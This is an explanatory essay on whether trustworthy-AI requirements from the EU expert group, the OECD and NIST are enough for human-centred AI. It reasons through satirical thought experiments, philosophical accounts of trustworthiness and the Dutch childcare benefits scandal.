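# Why trustworthy-AI requirements may be necessary but not sufficient for human-centred AI

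## The requirements, the aim, and what the claim says

Governments, standards bodies and companies call artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthy when it meets a list of requirements, such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. Human-centred AI is built and used to improve human welfare and freedom while respecting fundamental rights. The officials who write the lists generally intend trustworthy AI to bring about human-centred AI. The claim is that the requirements are necessary but not sufficient for human-centred AI, meaning that AI cannot serve people well without meeting them but can meet them all and still fail people.

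A hospital that has worked through a list of trustworthy-AI requirements wants to know whether it has finished, and a regulator has to decide what else to look at. If a bank buys a model to score loan applications, the firm that built the model is the provider, and the bank is the deployer because it uses the model on people. Each applicant is an affected person, someone whose life the system touches whether or not she uses it. The provider and the bank can meet every requirement on the list, but that doesn't show whether the applicants are better off.

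### The 2019 guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) is the usual reference point in Europe. The European Commission set up the group in June 2018, with 52 members from academia, civil society and industry. The group published a draft that December, which drew more than 500 comments, and the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are voluntary, but binding rules came later with the EU's AI Act.

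The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. A lawful system complies with applicable laws, and an ethical one also respects values the law may not cover. Robustness is both technical and social, because a well-meant system can still do damage when it breaks or is used in settings its builders did not foresee. The group wrote mainly about ethics and robustness and did not address what the law requires.

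The group based the requirements on four ethical principles, which it derived from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people should be able to find out what a system is for and why it decided as it did. The group acknowledged that the principles can conflict. Predictive policing, for instance, may prevent some crime while intruding on the liberty and privacy of the people under surveillance.

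The seven requirements turn these principles into things an organisation can do. The loan model supplies an example for each.

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions of their own, and someone can monitor, correct or override the system. A loan officer at the bank can reverse a refusal.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate and reliable, withstands attack, and has a fallback for when something goes wrong. If an income figure arrives garbled, the application goes to a clerk.
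3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, controls who has access to it and checks its quality. The bank does not comb an applicant's card payments for signs of illness.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, what it can and cannot do, and how it reached a decision. The refusal letter tells the applicant that a model scored her and that her short employment record counted most.
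5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, whatever their disabilities. The bank compares refusal rates for men and women with the same repayment prospects, and its form works with a screen reader.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people in general, future generations included, and does not wreck the environment. The bank looks into whether automated refusals are cutting a poor district off from credit.
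7. Accountability: someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people who suffer harm can obtain redress. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refused gets the decision reversed.

The requirements cover more than their titles suggest. Fairness includes involving the people a system affects, and accountability includes redress, meaning a working way for a harmed person to get a decision corrected or the harm compensated. Human oversight takes several forms, of which an official clicking "approve" is only the narrowest. With a human in the loop, a person can step into each decision. With a human on the loop, a person takes part in the design and watches the system run. A human in command decides about the activity as a whole, including whether to use the system at all.

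The group presented the seven requirements as a non-exhaustive list and wrote that no assessment list will ever be exhaustive. In its account, achieving trustworthy AI has little to do with ticking boxes. Organisations have to keep identifying requirements, evaluating solutions and improving outcomes for as long as the system runs, and involve stakeholders as they do it. The group also called each component of trustworthy AI (lawful, ethical, robust) necessary but not sufficient for it. That remark is about what makes AI trustworthy. It leaves open whether a trustworthy system is enough for human welfare and freedom, which the group did not guarantee. The claim under discussion is therefore an objection to assuming that the work is done once a list is completed, not a refutation of the guidelines.

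### ALTAI, the OECD and NIST

The guidelines came with a trial set of assessment questions, which organisations tested in the second half of 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part. On 17 July 2020 the group presented a revised version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). ALTAI keeps the same seven requirements and adds questions that an organisation answers about itself. The group shortened the list, separated legal obligations from recommendations and used fewer adjectives that readers could interpret loosely.

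The web version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explains that organisations may pick the elements that suit their system and add others as they see fit. This is sensible because a bank and a hospital face different risks, but it also means that two organisations can both report having used ALTAI after answering quite different questions. The group warns against box-ticking, yet the Commission describes ALTAI as a self-assessment "checklist" on its page for the High-Level Expert Group on AI guidelines.

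The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation make a political commitment that is not legally binding. Its five principles, which the OECD last revised in May 2024, largely overlap with the EU list. The first covers well-being, inclusive growth and sustainable development. The others cover human rights and democratic values (including fairness and privacy), transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. Human oversight appears among the safeguards for human rights rather than as a separate principle. For people adversely affected by an AI system, the OECD asks only for enough information to challenge its output, whereas the EU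 group also asks for accessible redress.

But the OECD text also has a second part, addressed to governments, that has no counterpart among the EU group's seven requirements. It says that governments should prepare workers for changes in the labour market, support people displaced by AI, and aim for the benefits to be shared broadly and fairly. No provider could meet these conditions by improving its model. The governments that adopted the Recommendation evidently thought that a good outcome depends partly on things outside any AI system.

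The corresponding list in the United States comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It also has seven items, though not the same seven: AI systems should be accurate and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, transparent and accountable, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, which includes managing harmful bias. Human oversight and societal well-being are not separate items. The list may change, because the White House instructed NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revision is under way.

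NIST is more explicit than the other bodies about the limits of a list of requirements. In the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), it calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness, but warns that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not ensure a trustworthy system, because they conflict with each other. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate where data are sparse, and the loss of accuracy can then affect fairness. Measurement can reveal such a trade-off, but in NIST's view, how to resolve it depends on the values at play in the setting. NIST adds that a system can be secure, private and transparent but still inaccurate, and that reducing harmful bias does not make a system fair if disabled people cannot use it. Like the EU group, NIST is writing here about trustworthiness, not about the further question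 of whether trustworthiness leaves people better off.

### Two meanings of "human-centred"

Designers and policymakers use the term differently. For designers, the human is the user. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) set out to show that good design can combine high levels of computer automation and human control. He puts automation and control on separate scales, whereas an older view put them on a single scale, where more automation meant less control. A phone camera is high on both scales because software sets the focus and exposure instantly, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment and can override the settings. He hopes such designs will help people perform much better and also gain in mastery, creativity and responsibility. His laboratory's overview, the University of Maryland HCIL's *Human-Centered Artificial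 Intelligence*, adds a change of goal for AI research, from emulating humans to empowering them.

In policy, the "human" in "human-centred" means something closer to humanity as a whole. The EU group wrote in its guidelines that AI should serve humanity and the common good, and that its purpose should be to make people better off and freer. ALTAI's introduction similarly refers to individual flourishing and the common good, and the OECD speaks of a "human-centric approach to trustworthy AI". This aim is much larger than good design, and vaguer. Anton Sigfrids and colleagues have objected that policymakers took the term from design without reworking it for government.

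The two meanings can lead to different judgements of the bank's loan model. The model's user is the officer who reads the scores. Her screen may be a good example of human-centred design, fast, clear and easy to overrule, and it can still help her turn down people who would have repaid. A test that considered only the user would miss the applicants, who never see the screen. The policy meaning therefore has to be the starting point, with enough added to make it checkable.

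An outcome is human-centred only if the people affected are better off, their rights are intact and they have a say in how the system is used. "Better off" means compared with what would have happened without the system, which is often hard to establish. The rights condition is needed because an average gain can hide harm to some people. For example, a loan model that lowers interest rates for most customers but refuses one ethnic group has not produced a human-centred outcome, however large the total saving. The requirement for a say keeps something of the designers' concern with control and extends it to people who are not users. That say can be weak, as when a deployer consults people without acting on their views, or strong enough to stop a project. The same standard applies to a chatbot and a welfare-fraud model, and it is demanding enough that many institutions that use no AI would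 fail it.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is one without which the outcome cannot occur, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees the outcome. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run, but a full tank is not sufficient, because the battery may be flat. Removing the engine is sufficient to stop the car from running but not necessary, since an empty tank also stops it. A petrol car that runs on an empty tank would refute the claim that fuel is necessary, while a car that has a full tank but will not start is enough to refute the claim that fuel is sufficient.

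The claim about AI works in the same way, except that its second half denies that the requirements are sufficient. A single bad outcome with all the requirements met proves that half. A given requirement is not necessary if even one good outcome occurs without it.

| | Human-centred outcome | No human-centred outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements met | Fits the claim, proves neither half | Refutes sufficiency |
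| A requirement missing | Refutes the necessity of that requirement | Fits the claim, does not prove necessity |

Scandals tend to fall in the bottom right-hand cell, where an organisation did not meet a requirement and people suffered. On its own, such a case shows that the unmet requirement and the harm occurred together, not that the requirement was necessary. To learn more, one has to trace how the harm came about and ask whether meeting the requirement would have prevented it. Even then, the conclusion applies only to that system and others like it. Any number of such cases would still not prove that a good outcome is impossible without the requirement.

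Taken strictly, the claim that the requirements are necessary is too strong. Hardly any user of a junk-mail filter could get an explanation of why it caught a particular message. Yet the filter leaves people better off and their rights intact, and they can correct it by recovering messages from the junk folder. The EU group acknowledged in its guidelines that a system for recommending music does not raise the same concerns as one that proposes critical medical treatment. NIST likewise holds that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. The claim is plausible only for systems that greatly affect people's lives, and even then perhaps not for every requirement, because something else may serve the same purpose. For example, a loan applicant who gets no explanation from her bank may come to no harm if another lender will consider her case afresh.

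The wording of the requirements can make sufficiency close to true by definition. Under societal well-being, the EU group asks that AI systems "should benefit all human beings". If a system met that requirement only by actually benefiting everyone, no system that left people worse off could meet the whole list. A claim about sufficiency is therefore informative only if one can check the requirements separately from the outcome. So the bank meets the requirement on societal well-being when it has studied how its refusals affect the poor district and has acted on the findings, however the district then fares.

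### On paper and in fact

An organisation meets a requirement on paper when it can produce the right document, such as a policy, a completed questionnaire or a form naming the person responsible, but it meets the requirement in practice when what the document describes happens and works. If a bank's manual allows a loan officer to reverse any refusal, but she has 300 files a day and her manager queries every reversal, the bank has oversight only on paper.

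ALTAI's own questions show how the gap arises. The group recommends that, before starting on the list itself, an organisation carry out an impact assessment, which documents how the system may affect people's rights. It offers sample questions for this under the heading *Fundamental Rights*. Several are about whether the organisation has processes, for instance to test for discrimination during development and use, or to rectify it. The bank could truthfully answer yes if it ran a test once a year and nobody read the results. Other questions are about the system itself, such as whether it respects the rights of the child, but the organisation is still assessing itself, and even a sincere answer is only as reliable as the organisation's knowledge.

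That knowledge is often missing. For *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts about the use of AI in fields such as asylum, education and employment. It concluded that many of the people who develop, sell and use these systems do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically, and that awareness of the different rights at stake remains low. Interviews cannot show how common the problem is across a whole market, but these suggest that much paper compliance is done in good faith by people who fill in the form as well as they can and do not know what they have overlooked.

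The distinction changes what a bad outcome can show. If an organisation had only the documents, the harm that followed shows that documents are not sufficient, which few people would dispute, but it does not test the requirements themselves. The requirements are shown to be insufficient only if people came to harm even though the organisation had actually met them. After any disaster, however, a defender of the list can decide that some requirement cannot really have been met. Settling what counts as meeting a requirement before looking at how people fared prevents this. For example, a loan officer who had the authority, time and information to reverse a refusal, and who sometimes did reverse one, has exercised oversight, even if an applicant she turned down deserved the loan.

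## A thought experiment: a fair, accountable and transparent system for killing people

One bad outcome with all the requirements met is enough to show that they are not sufficient. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) invents an extreme example. It is a satire, written as a serious research paper, about a company that uses an algorithm to select elderly people and turns them into food. It draws on Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* of 1729, which recommended Irish infants as food for the rich. The paper targets a shorter list of requirements than the EU group's: fairness, accountability and transparency. The terms mean much the same on both lists, except that fairness in the paper is only the absence of biases that produce discriminatory outcomes.

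### The audit

The fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, begins with volunteers and pays their families. When too few people volunteer, it uses an algorithm to search social media and communications data for people with few social ties, then image-recognition software to pick out those who look older than 60. Drones collect anyone who meets both criteria. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company asks a team of researchers to make it ethical.

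The researchers start with fairness. They run the algorithm on 900 photographs of employees and their relatives, who have "consented" through their employment contracts. It selects 44.6% of white cisgender (non-transgender) men but less than 4% of every group of transgender or non-binary people. The engineers then add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour. After this change, the selection rates for all 30 combinations of race and gender lie between 41.2% and 56.9%.

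| Group | Selected before the audit | Selected after |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White cisgender women | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Latino cisgender men | 16.9% | 56.9% |
| African-American cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| White transgender women | 3.2% | 46.3% |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander non-binary people | 0.7% | 47.0% |

The rate for white cisgender men does not change. The gaps close because the rate for every other group goes up, which raises the simple average across the 30 groups from 9% to 50%. This still counts as progress in the audit, because comparing groups does not show how many people the company should be killing.

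Better measurement would not make the system acceptable. The researchers say they will check whether errors fall evenly across groups, though their tables give only selection rates. An error here is a mistake about someone's age or social life, so an algorithm that made no errors would send the drones to exactly the people the company wanted to kill.

The researchers next make the system accountable by adding two complaints procedures, since the first version had none. The drone tells people that the algorithm has selected them and gives them ten seconds to object. Those who object in time speak to a customer-service operator, who explains the classification, listens to anything the algorithm may have overlooked, and confirms or reverses the decision. If the person dies, the relatives receive the serial numbers of the food products concerned and have 30 days to appeal, though the company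 cannot bring the person back and instead offers a replacement elderly person at a discount.

For transparency, the drone also recites the variables behind the decision and the person's score on each. The variables include phone records, the number of Facebook friends, and the number of birthday and Christmas cards from relatives. People who narrowly escape selection get the same information by letter. The company gives up its right to sue outside researchers who examine its software, and opens a website where the public can upload their own photographs and experiment with the model. This makes Logan-Nolan more open to scrutiny than many real firms, where commercial secrecy often keeps auditors out.

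### The argument

The satire amounts to a short argument:

1. If fairness, accountability and transparency were sufficient for an ethical system, every system that had them would be ethical.
2. After the audit, the mulching system has them.
3. The mulching system is not ethical, because it kills people for food against their will.
4. Therefore, fairness, accountability and transparency are not sufficient.

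The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody will deny the third premise. The system can be imaginary as long as the argument is directed at the claim that fairness, accountability and transparency guarantee a good result. The argument doesn't count against the weaker claim that real systems with these properties usually turn out well, because an invented case is no evidence of how often they do.

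The second premise is questionable. Ten seconds with a drone is too little for a real appeal, and the fairness audit compared races and genders although the system selects people by age. But both faults could be fixed without saving many lives. Even if everyone had ten weeks, a lawyer and an independent tribunal, a tribunal that could ask only whether the person is really over 60 and isolated would release those whom the algorithm misclassified and send the rest to be killed. A lottery among adults of all ages would remove the age discrimination.

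A defender of the list could answer that real accountability would let the tribunal ask whether the company should kill anyone, and that no killing of this kind is fair to the victim. Reading the requirements this way makes the list sufficient by definition, and an auditor would have to decide by some other means whether the purpose was acceptable before applying it.

Keyes and colleagues raise the main objection in the voice of researchers who cannot see its force. Critics might complain, they write, that the audit treated moral problems as faults in the data or the deployment, when the real trouble was that "they're making people into sausage". Critics might also charge that the auditors gave the company scientific approval and helped to make the machine look inevitable. An audit can therefore be harmful as well as insufficient, because it can make a bad system easier to defend. The satire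 illustrates this danger but does not show how common it is.

### The sequel

Seven years later, two of the three authors continued the satire with new collaborators. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) satirises pluralistic alignment, a line of research that tries to fit AI models to the values of different communities instead of a single set of values. Its fictional company sells ValueMulch, a language model that chooses victims according to local preferences. Customers can select a ready-made moral code, such as "Dignity-First Mulching", or upload their own as a document or sacred text.

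The company tests its product in 32 communities. The test succeeds if the model selects each group, including immigrants, disabled people and dissidents, at the rate the community prefers. In the three communities for which the paper gives figures, the error never exceeds 0.04. A separate safety test of 4,000 scenarios checks, among other things, whether the model cites the correct section of the community's moral code when it selects people. The paper says this test does not measure moral correctness but is widely used.

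Some of the satire concerns bad research. The company buys personal data from brokers, discards survey complaints as outliers and replaces them with answers made up by an AI. Honest data would not solve the problem, because if most of a community wanted its dissidents dead, a model based on an accurate survey would be aligned with the community and would still be as lethal.

One satisfied resident says, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill." A say in how the system is used is part of a human-centred outcome, but these residents can influence only who dies and cannot shut the system down. The company regards a community that rejects mulching altogether as a problem, because a model aligned with that community's values might produce "anti-mulching outcomes".

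In a footnote, Hong and colleagues drop the satire to say that they do not think all alignment practices are evil. They claim only that if treating values as a technical problem allows systems to do harm, then treating values that way may not be enough. The satire supports that claim, but it gives no reason to object to a developer who adapts a model to local values within fixed limits on what anyone may do to people, or who accepts a community's refusal.

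### What the EU list rules out

Neither satire is a counterexample to the EU group's guidelines. The guidelines require trustworthy AI to be lawful, and abducting and killing pensioners is a crime. Even if a parliament legalised it, the company's system would still violate the first of the seven requirements, which includes respect for fundamental rights. The guidelines draw on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose first two articles protect human dignity and the right to life.

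The group also ruled out the defence that the food is worth the deaths. Smuha (2019), a lawyer who coordinated the group for the European Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group added a section on trade-offs because people who commented on the draft wanted to know what to do when principles conflict. But the group excluded some rights, such as human dignity, from any weighing, and wrote that a system for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists "should not proceed in that form".

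This works well against mulching. The guidelines are much less decisive about purposes that are lawful and violate no absolute right. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) made "ethical purpose" one of two components of trustworthy AI, but defined it as complying with fundamental rights and regulations and respecting core principles and values. This definition described how people should develop and use AI more than what they should use it for. The draft also included a principle of beneficence, or "do good".

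Neither "ethical purpose" nor the principle of beneficence appears in the final text in its draft form. Commenters had complained that the draft confused law with ethics, which at worst suggested "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. The group responded by splitting "ethical purpose" into a lawful component and an ethical one. According to Smuha, beneficence was among the group's most controversial subjects, and disagreements often cut across industry, academia and civil society. The final guidelines have four principles and omit beneficence, although the requirement on societal well-being reflects part of it.

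A hypothetical gambling website uses a model to find the customers most likely to keep playing and sends them offers, which is legal in its country. The model is accurate and the data are secure. Customers know that software chooses the offers, staff can override it, and complaints get a proper hearing. The firm has studied the effect on gamblers, as it must under the requirement on societal well-being, and has capped monthly losses in response. Its managers considered whether to use the model at all and decided to keep it.

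Critics will say that nobody should use AI to keep people gambling, while the firm will say that adults may spend their money as they like. Someone could argue that the offers weaken customers' ability to make their own decisions, which the first requirement protects, but the firm would deny it, leaving the dispute unresolved. The requirements oblige the firm to consider the question but do not contain an answer. The same is true of scoring welfare claimants for fraud, a lawful purpose that some claimants reject.

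The EU group apparently did not expect its requirements to settle every such dispute. It listed some uses separately as critical concerns, including covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, it called on the authorities to explore binding rules for these concerns and wrote that the guidelines were "not enough" to ensure that Europe would get the benefits of trustworthy AI.

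So a weaker form of the argument from purpose still holds. An organisation can meet the seven requirements while pursuing a lawful aim that leaves the people affected worse off, or that they would reject if given the choice. The mulching machine cannot show this, because its purpose is neither lawful nor in dispute, so the evidence has to come from real systems.

### Where an AI system's obligations come from

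Calling a machine trustworthy may seem odd when it reliably does something terrible. Whether it is a mistake depends on what trustworthiness is, which lists of trustworthy-AI requirements do not explain. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Simion and Kelp (2023) object that such lists lack an underlying reason for including one property rather than another. Without such a reason, a list may fit familiar systems but go wrong on unfamiliar ones.

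Their own account starts with trustworthy people, who are disposed to fulfil their obligations. An AI system can have obligations too, in the modest sense that there are things it is supposed to do. These obligations come from its function, which is partly what the designer intended. Artefacts can also acquire a function from their history, when earlier examples had a useful effect that helps explain why such things still exist. A knife is supposed to cut because its maker meant it to and because knives have long been useful for cutting.

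A system's design can conflict with its historical function. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection system that its designers made crash whenever it encounters a common tumour. It works as designed, but it is a bad cancer detector because such systems exist to find tumours. In their account, the historical function overrides the design in such conflicts. The account also explains why requirements vary between systems. A credit-scoring model should be explainable because people need to know why a lender rejected them if they are to improve their score. A diagnostic system need not be particularly explainable to patients, who on this view would understand little of a complicated diagnosis however much they were told.

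The design function of Logan-Nolan's algorithm is to find old and lonely people. If it finds them dependably, it is trustworthy at that task. If mulching fed customers so cheaply that other companies copied it, selecting victims would also become a historical function, because the account does not require the benefit to reach everyone the system affects.

Critics have pressed this point with YouTube's recommender system, which could perfectly fulfil its function of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, accept that the system would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, though not at preventing the spread of conspiracy theories, which is not part of its function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly kills when the boss orders it. His promptness makes him a more trustworthy gang member, but the killing is still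 abhorrent. In their view, moral norms govern whether and how people should use an AI system, but do not affect how trustworthy it is.

If they are right, it is unsurprising that trustworthiness is not sufficient. A system can be as trustworthy as possible and still serve a purpose that nobody should pursue. Besides checking that a system is trustworthy, a hospital or a bank would always have to ask whether to use it at all.

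The rival account also ties trustworthiness to obligations, but it derives them from the norms that should govern the social practice an AI system joins. Medical diagnosis, for example, detects disease and also helps patients decide about treatment and plan their lives. If doctors come to rely on a diagnostic system so heavily that they can no longer explain a diagnosis themselves, the system has an obligation to provide explanations, even if its only function was to detect tumours.

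Whether a system with a bad purpose violates the norms of a practice depends on how one describes the practice. If Logan-Nolan's drones are part of the practice of caring for the old, they severely violate its norms. But if the practice is mulching, the norms that best serve its aim might require faster drones. The account therefore needs a moral test for practices themselves. One suggestion is to count as social practices only patterns of behaviour that benefit everyone or let people hold each other properly accountable.

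Kelp and Simion reply that YouTube's recommendations might then not belong to any social practice, in which case the account would not apply to them. They also consider applying moral norms directly to any machine that takes over a human role, but find it implausible that factory machines acquired moral duties when they replaced workers. This second objection is weaker than the first, because we can hold a machine to the standards of the job it does and still hold its owner responsible when it falls short.

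If a moral test is added to the practice account, the mulching machine is untrustworthy because of its purpose. Trustworthiness then comes closer to being sufficient for a good outcome, but only because somebody has already judged the purpose. The function account also requires that judgement, but after trustworthiness has been assessed.

On a third view, set out by Song (2023) in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy behaviour from the other agents involved. The EU group's position is similar, since its guidelines apply the word "trustworthy" to all the actors and processes around a system as well as to the system itself. Logan-Nolan clearly fails this test. But a well-meaning organisation might pass it and still do damage. Kelp and Simion point out that a network can inflict systemic injustice, such as racism, even when everyone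 in it has goodwill and every machine is reliable.

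## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: are the requirements necessary?

Between 2013 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit applications for staff to check. In the same years it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and pushed many of them into poverty. The authority fell short on all seven of the EU group's requirements, which appeared only in 2019. The inquiries that followed let us trace, at least roughly, which of these failures did the damage.

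### A benefit without a hardship clause

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, from a third for the richest families to 96% for the poorest. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so parents who received too much have to repay the excess. Because the poorest families receive the most, they can also face the largest repayments.

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, a parliamentary committee that questioned ministers under oath, traces the scandal back to 2004. The Council of State, which advises on bills, had recommended a clause letting officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the benefits office would have to work like a machine and that exceptions would put sand in the gears.

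In 2013 news broke that a Bulgarian gang had collected Dutch benefits using false addresses. The government promised tougher checks before payment and gave the benefits office an extra €25 million to carry them out. The office had to earn this money back every year by paying out less in error.

### The risk model

The model was one of the new checks. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, sets out how it worked. Staff trained it on thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. It used a few dozen indicators, such as income, the number of children and the distance between home and nursery, and gave more weight to those that best separated the two groups. Every month, before the office paid out, the model gave each new or changed application a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05,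 and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials then checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, without seeing the scores or the reasons for them.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one raised the score. People with dual nationality counted as Dutch. According to the finance ministry, the office included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its investigation in July 2020 as *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on living lawfully in the Netherlands, but the model had no indicator for this. The data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality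 was unlawful, because something less intrusive would have been enough, and discriminatory, because nothing justified the unequal treatment. It could document the practice from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority dated it back to 2013. Staff dropped the indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had decided that it was unfair.

Dropping the indicator earlier would not have made the selection even across groups. Among the 1,000 highest scores, single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented. The ministry attributed this partly to poor families receiving the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias. A later government analysis found that a second indicator, linked to applicants' citizen service numbers, also had a discriminatory effect.

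Officials also used nationality outside the model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

### What happened to a flagged family

An official asked the parent for documents, such as the childcare contract and proof of payment. A new applicant got no money in the meantime, sometimes for months. Amnesty International writes that the tax authority suspended payments to parents already receiving the benefit, but the finance ministry maintains that it kept paying them the old amount and held back only the increase.

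Under what the Dutch call the "all-or-nothing" approach, a parent could lose the whole year's benefit if the official found a single flaw. *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), in which a second parliamentary inquiry answers questions from MPs, gives examples of such flaws, including a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate and a missing signature. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, the state paid €9,000, and the mother paid only €600 of her €1,000 share. She had to repay the full €9,000. If the office had recalculated her benefit from the €9,600 that the nursery received, she would have owed €360.

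Parents in debt could normally repay in instalments they could afford, and after two years the authority stopped pursuing the rest. It refused this arrangement to anyone it accused of intent or gross negligence. Those people had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and if they failed, the authority could seize their car or force the sale of their house. Between 2012 and 2019 it labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people this way, mostly over childcare benefit. The ministry later reviewed a sample and judged 94% of the labels unjustified by current standards. A label also counted as unjustified if officials had not properly recorded or explained their reasons, so the 94% may include people who had made mistakes.

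Parents could also lose their benefits without being selected by the model. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies, and the benefits office stopped payments to all parents who used a suspect agency, before looking at any of them individually. Senior officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80% of the parents were at fault. The 2020 committee found no figures to support this ratio. In the best-known case, involving several hundred families, the office carried on even after investigators concluded that the agency had committed no fraud.

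The National Ombudsman condemned the treatment of those families in August 2017, but ministers thought it was an isolated case until 2019. On 17 December 2020 the committee reported that lawmakers, the tax authority and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law, and that for years the parents had not stood a chance. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

Nobody knows exactly how many parents the authority wrongly accused. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 had come forward as victims and 19,000 of them had received €30,000 or more. The flat-rate payment of €30,000 came from a decree that the cabinet attached to its response to the committee, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021). It was meant to be quick, but parents with larger losses faced a procedure so complicated that it was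 almost unworkable. In April 2024 the second inquiry observed that compensation was not going well and was causing much discontent and distrust. In December 2024 the government had still not decided whether to offer people anything for having been selected by the model.

### Which requirements the authority breached

| Requirement | What went wrong | Harm that meeting it would probably have prevented |
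|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Officials decided every flagged case but did not know why it was in front of them, and strict rules left them little room | Some wrong cuts, for instance after the office had lost a parent's documents |
| Technical robustness and safety | Staff tested the technology but hardly considered the results as a whole | Some needless checks and delays |
| Privacy and data governance | The office used nationality unlawfully and adopted an impact assessment only in March 2021, after it had scrapped the model | Scoring by citizenship |
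| Transparency | Parents could not find out which document was missing or wrong | Debts that one letter or phone call could have averted |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Foreign parents got higher scores for being foreign | Unequal selection, though not the size of the debts |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Nobody in charge studied what the checks did to poor families | Possibly several years of the practice |
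| Accountability | Objections dragged on, and the courts upheld full repayment | Most of the financial ruin |

The entry on robustness may understate the problem. The finance ministry admitted that officials wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send documents or when the office failed to register documents it had received. Staff retrained the model on the outcomes of earlier checks, so some of these mistakes were probably among the "incorrect" applications used to calculate its weights. Staff also used a random sample of applications, which would have reduced the error without removing it.

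The accountability failure extended to the regulator. In July 2017 the tax authority assured the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks, and the head of the benefits office corrected this almost two years later. The regulator eventually fined the tax authority €2.75 million, Computable reported, but the fine did nothing for the parents.

### Separating the algorithm from the law

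The model affected which parents got into trouble, and the repayment rules determined how much they owed. If the office had picked applications by lottery, foreign and single parents would not have been singled out for extra checks, but any selected parent who had forgotten a signature would still have owed a year's benefit. If the office had used the biased model with proportionate repayment, foreign parents would still have suffered discrimination and waited longer for their money, which is a serious wrong, but the mother in the example would have owed €360.

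"The law" is slightly misleading here, because no statute required the all-or-nothing approach. In 2009 the state's own lawyer advised the benefits office to assess each case individually and saw room for partial awards, but called the strict approach arguable. The office chose the strict approach and defended it in court. The Council of State upheld it until October 2019, and each ruling made it harder for officials to change course. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the report of the second inquiry, by the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, concluded that wrong choices in designing, applying and amending the law had laid the basis for much of the misery. The committee's chair, Van Nispen (2024), told parliament that all three branches of the state had been blind.

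It is harder to establish how much of the harm came from the model. The 2020 committee could not answer this, because parliament had left risk profiles out of its remit. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office with its method checked by two outside professors, comes closest to measuring it. Over the years the model selected about 26,000 applications for childcare benefit and 67,000 for rent benefit, and officials reduced or stopped 60% to 70% of them. Of the more than 80,000 people involved, about 5,500 were also recognised victims of the scandal. They would make up less than a third of all victims even if the only victims were the 19,000 parents compensated by June 2021. Many more had come forward, so the real share is almost certainly smaller, and some of the 5,500 may have got into trouble for reasons unrelated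 to the model.

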